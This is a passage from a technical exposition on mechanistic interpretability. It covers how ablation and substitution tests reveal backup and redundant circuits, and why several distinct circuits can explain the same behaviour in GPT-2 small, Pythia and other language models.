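Joint removal is the first test to separate A and B from C. The substitution test then shows that C cannot replace A or B, no matter how much one scales it up. The last step shows that C stays irrelevant whichever part of the circuit is missing.

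In a trained network, other patterns can occur:

| Pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Zero has an effect; a mean or resampled value has none | the model needs the constant part of the signal but not the part that varies |
| No effect alone; joint removal does damage; putting either one back repairs it | substitutable, and a backup (A and B) |
| An effect alone; rescaling another component repairs it; the damages add up | substitutable, but not a backup |
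| Little effect alone; removing the other component improves the output | the two cancel each other, and neither can do the other's work |
| A close match exists, but no removal has any effect | a duplicate that the network does not use (C) |
| An effect alone that no other component repairs | not redundant |

Using similarity to choose candidates keeps the number of joint removals manageable. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the first step takes 288 runs over the prompts. With five candidates per head, the third step takes at most 720 joint removals, compared with 10,296 to test every pair. But a backup may carry a quite different signal from the component it replaces, so the list of candidates should also include components found by their effects, for example with Conditional Co-Ablation.

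Showing that a component is substitutable is easier than showing that it is irrelevant. One successful repair shows that a substitute exists on the prompts tested, but a single untested combination of removals can refute a claim of irrelevance.

### When several circuits fit

Even a flawless search can find several circuits that explain the behaviour equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this for a network like the toy one without C. The network's input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

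The four possible circuits are the empty one, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Components outside the circuit are set to 0, and the error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network give different outputs. The empty circuit has an error of p, and the other three have an error of 0. Choosing the smallest circuit with an error of 0 leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No rule that treats A and B alike can break this tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

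Interventions on single components distinguish the circuit {A, B} from {A} and {B}. Suppose X is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit {A} excludes B and still outputs 0. If a share q of all tests sets B to 1, {A} is wrong in at least q(1 − p) of them. The circuit {B} likewise fails when the researcher sets A to 1. Only {A, B} matches the network in every test.

Setting A to 0 when X is 1, as in the completeness test, also rules out {A}, because the network still outputs 1 while the circuit outputs 0. For this network, completeness and single interventions select the same circuit, but faithfulness and small size do not determine which circuit to choose. In large networks, interventions that separate the candidates are hard to find because redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out.

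The problem also occurs in small trained networks, not only in hand-built examples. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched its circuits exhaustively and found many that computed this without error. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations in terms of logic gates. In the jet classifier, eight of 200 randomly sampled six-head subsets performed at least as well as the proposed circuit, which suggests that about 320 of the 8,008 possible subsets would.

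### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their method uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep and sets all others to zero. After finding one circuit for the name task, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

Chen and colleagues report two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the model's edges. Both circuits choose the right name every time. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, unlike backups, which respond to damage.

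Other results in the paper weaken that conclusion. Deleting the first circuit's edges from the full model lowers accuracy to 46.2%, slightly below chance for a choice between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, like B in the toy network, the model should still succeed. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the model's other edges interfere with the second circuit once the first is gone. In both cases, the first circuit is not redundant in the full model.

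Circuits can also share an important core even when few of their edges overlap. Only 11 edges, 0.15% of the union, appeared in all 20 circuits found with the penalty, yet these 11 edges alone reached more than 90% accuracy. Overlap weights all edges equally, much as cosine similarity does with directions of the residual stream, so it can fail to reflect the few edges that matter most.

Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of three edges from the 11, and it chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The circuit runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so it lowers the logits of the names it attends to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head attends equally to all tokens. It would then lower the repeated name's logit about twice as much as the right name's, leaving the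 right name with the higher logit. This explanation is an inference from the circuit's structure. If it is correct, the circuit succeeds by a shortcut, since head 10.7 in the intact model attends mainly to the right name and lowers its logit.

The strictness of the output criterion also affects how similar the circuits are. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of another search method, Edge Pruning. When the circuit only had to score the right name above the wrong one, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges. When it had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution, as measured by KL divergence, the minimum rose to 34%. More circuits can meet a looser criterion, so part of the variety among circuits comes from how loose the criterion is.

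### Whether different circuits are interchangeable

If a search returns different circuits, they may be equivalent versions of one mechanism or may do different things. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions.

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue for equivalence. They gave five Pythia models sequences of unrelated words in which a five-word passage occurred twice. Each model had to predict the word that followed the passage's first occurrence. They ran ACDC on four groups of words, from rare to common, and on a mixture of all four, with three samples for each.

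In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same group of words. But a circuit from one sample was about as accurate on another, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017 depending on the model. To test whether the differences between groups reflected different computations, the study added the edges found only in one condition to those shared by all five. The added edges helped 81% to 97% as much in the other conditions as in their own, whereas edges that did something specific to rare words should have helped mainly on rare words.

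They also copied residual streams between runs on different groups of words. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied stream at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both runs used the same group. So the evidence for equivalence comes from the representation as well as the output.

Mahale (2026) argues against it in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would report the same explanation to a regulator, and varied the search method, the replacement value, the output measure and other defensible choices. For GPT-2 small and the name task, this produced 7,561 usable combinations. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. Statements derived from the circuits, which named the part of the model that contributed most and gave the circuit's size, differed in 73.2% of pairs.

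To test whether the circuits did the same thing, Mahale recorded which prompts each one answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts on average. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Its value was 0.015, so the circuits agreed hardly more often than if their errors had been independent.

Many of these circuits are poor explanations, however. They range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and the smallest third were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Differences in size also limit the overlap. About 18% of all pairs combine a circuit of 10 edges with one of 10,000, and such a pair can share at most 0.1% of its edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, the share of differing statements fell to 27.1%, which is still high for a claim about where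 in the model a behaviour is located.

Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%. Accurate circuits therefore succeeded on mostly the same prompts but tended to fail on different ones. This is consistent with the agreement of 78% to 93% that Bayat Makou and colleagues report between circuits in their larger models. Two circuits that are each right with probability a, and whose errors are independent, agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². For the average accuracies in those models, 88% to 96%, this comes to 79% to 92%, which is about what they observed. The observed agreement therefore does not show that the circuits fail on the same examples. The transfer and copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues are stronger evidence.

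The two sets of findings are compatible if "interchangeable" means equally accurate on average. In that sense, circuits found by one search method with fixed settings can be interchangeable, but circuits found by different methods and settings often are not. Even the first result depends on the value used to replace the missing edges. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used zeros, circuits from the three largest Pythia models almost stopped working.

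Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a component in the circuit, not just the edges the search selected. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. A circuit that appears faithful when whole components are kept may therefore rely on edges that the search had classed as redundant.

Two circuits can be interchangeable even if some of the edges that differ between them are not redundant. An edge in the first circuit may be missing from the second because it was irrelevant or because another edge took its place. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that their comparison does not show which edges in a circuit are irrelevant to it.

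### Searching for a backup circuit

A more direct way to look for a second mechanism is to remove the first and search again. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* for the distinction between living and lifeless things. A model should favour a noun such as "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the" and one such as "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the".

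The experiments covered GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A gradient-based method ranked the edges, and the circuit was the smallest top-ranked set that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts. It contained 1.7% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other models. Repeating the search on three samples gave circuits that overlapped by 80% to 100%. The method is therefore consistent, but other methods might still find different circuits.

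Only a small part of each circuit was indispensable. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced the restored share to below 10% in every model, while removing other sets of 20 edges reduced it much less. Punzo and colleagues then deleted either the top 20 edges or the whole circuit and ran the search again on what was left. They found no strong backup circuit in either case.

Searching after the removal is correct because a gradient-based search of the intact model can miss a backup that has no influence until the primary fails. The result is evidence against a complete second route from input to output, but weaker evidence against backups for individual components. The edge from the input to the first MLP, which prepares information about the verb for later layers, was among the highest-ranked. Deleting this edge may disable any later backup that needs the same information. Finding such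 a backup would require leaving the early part of the circuit intact, removing only the later components, and repeating the search.
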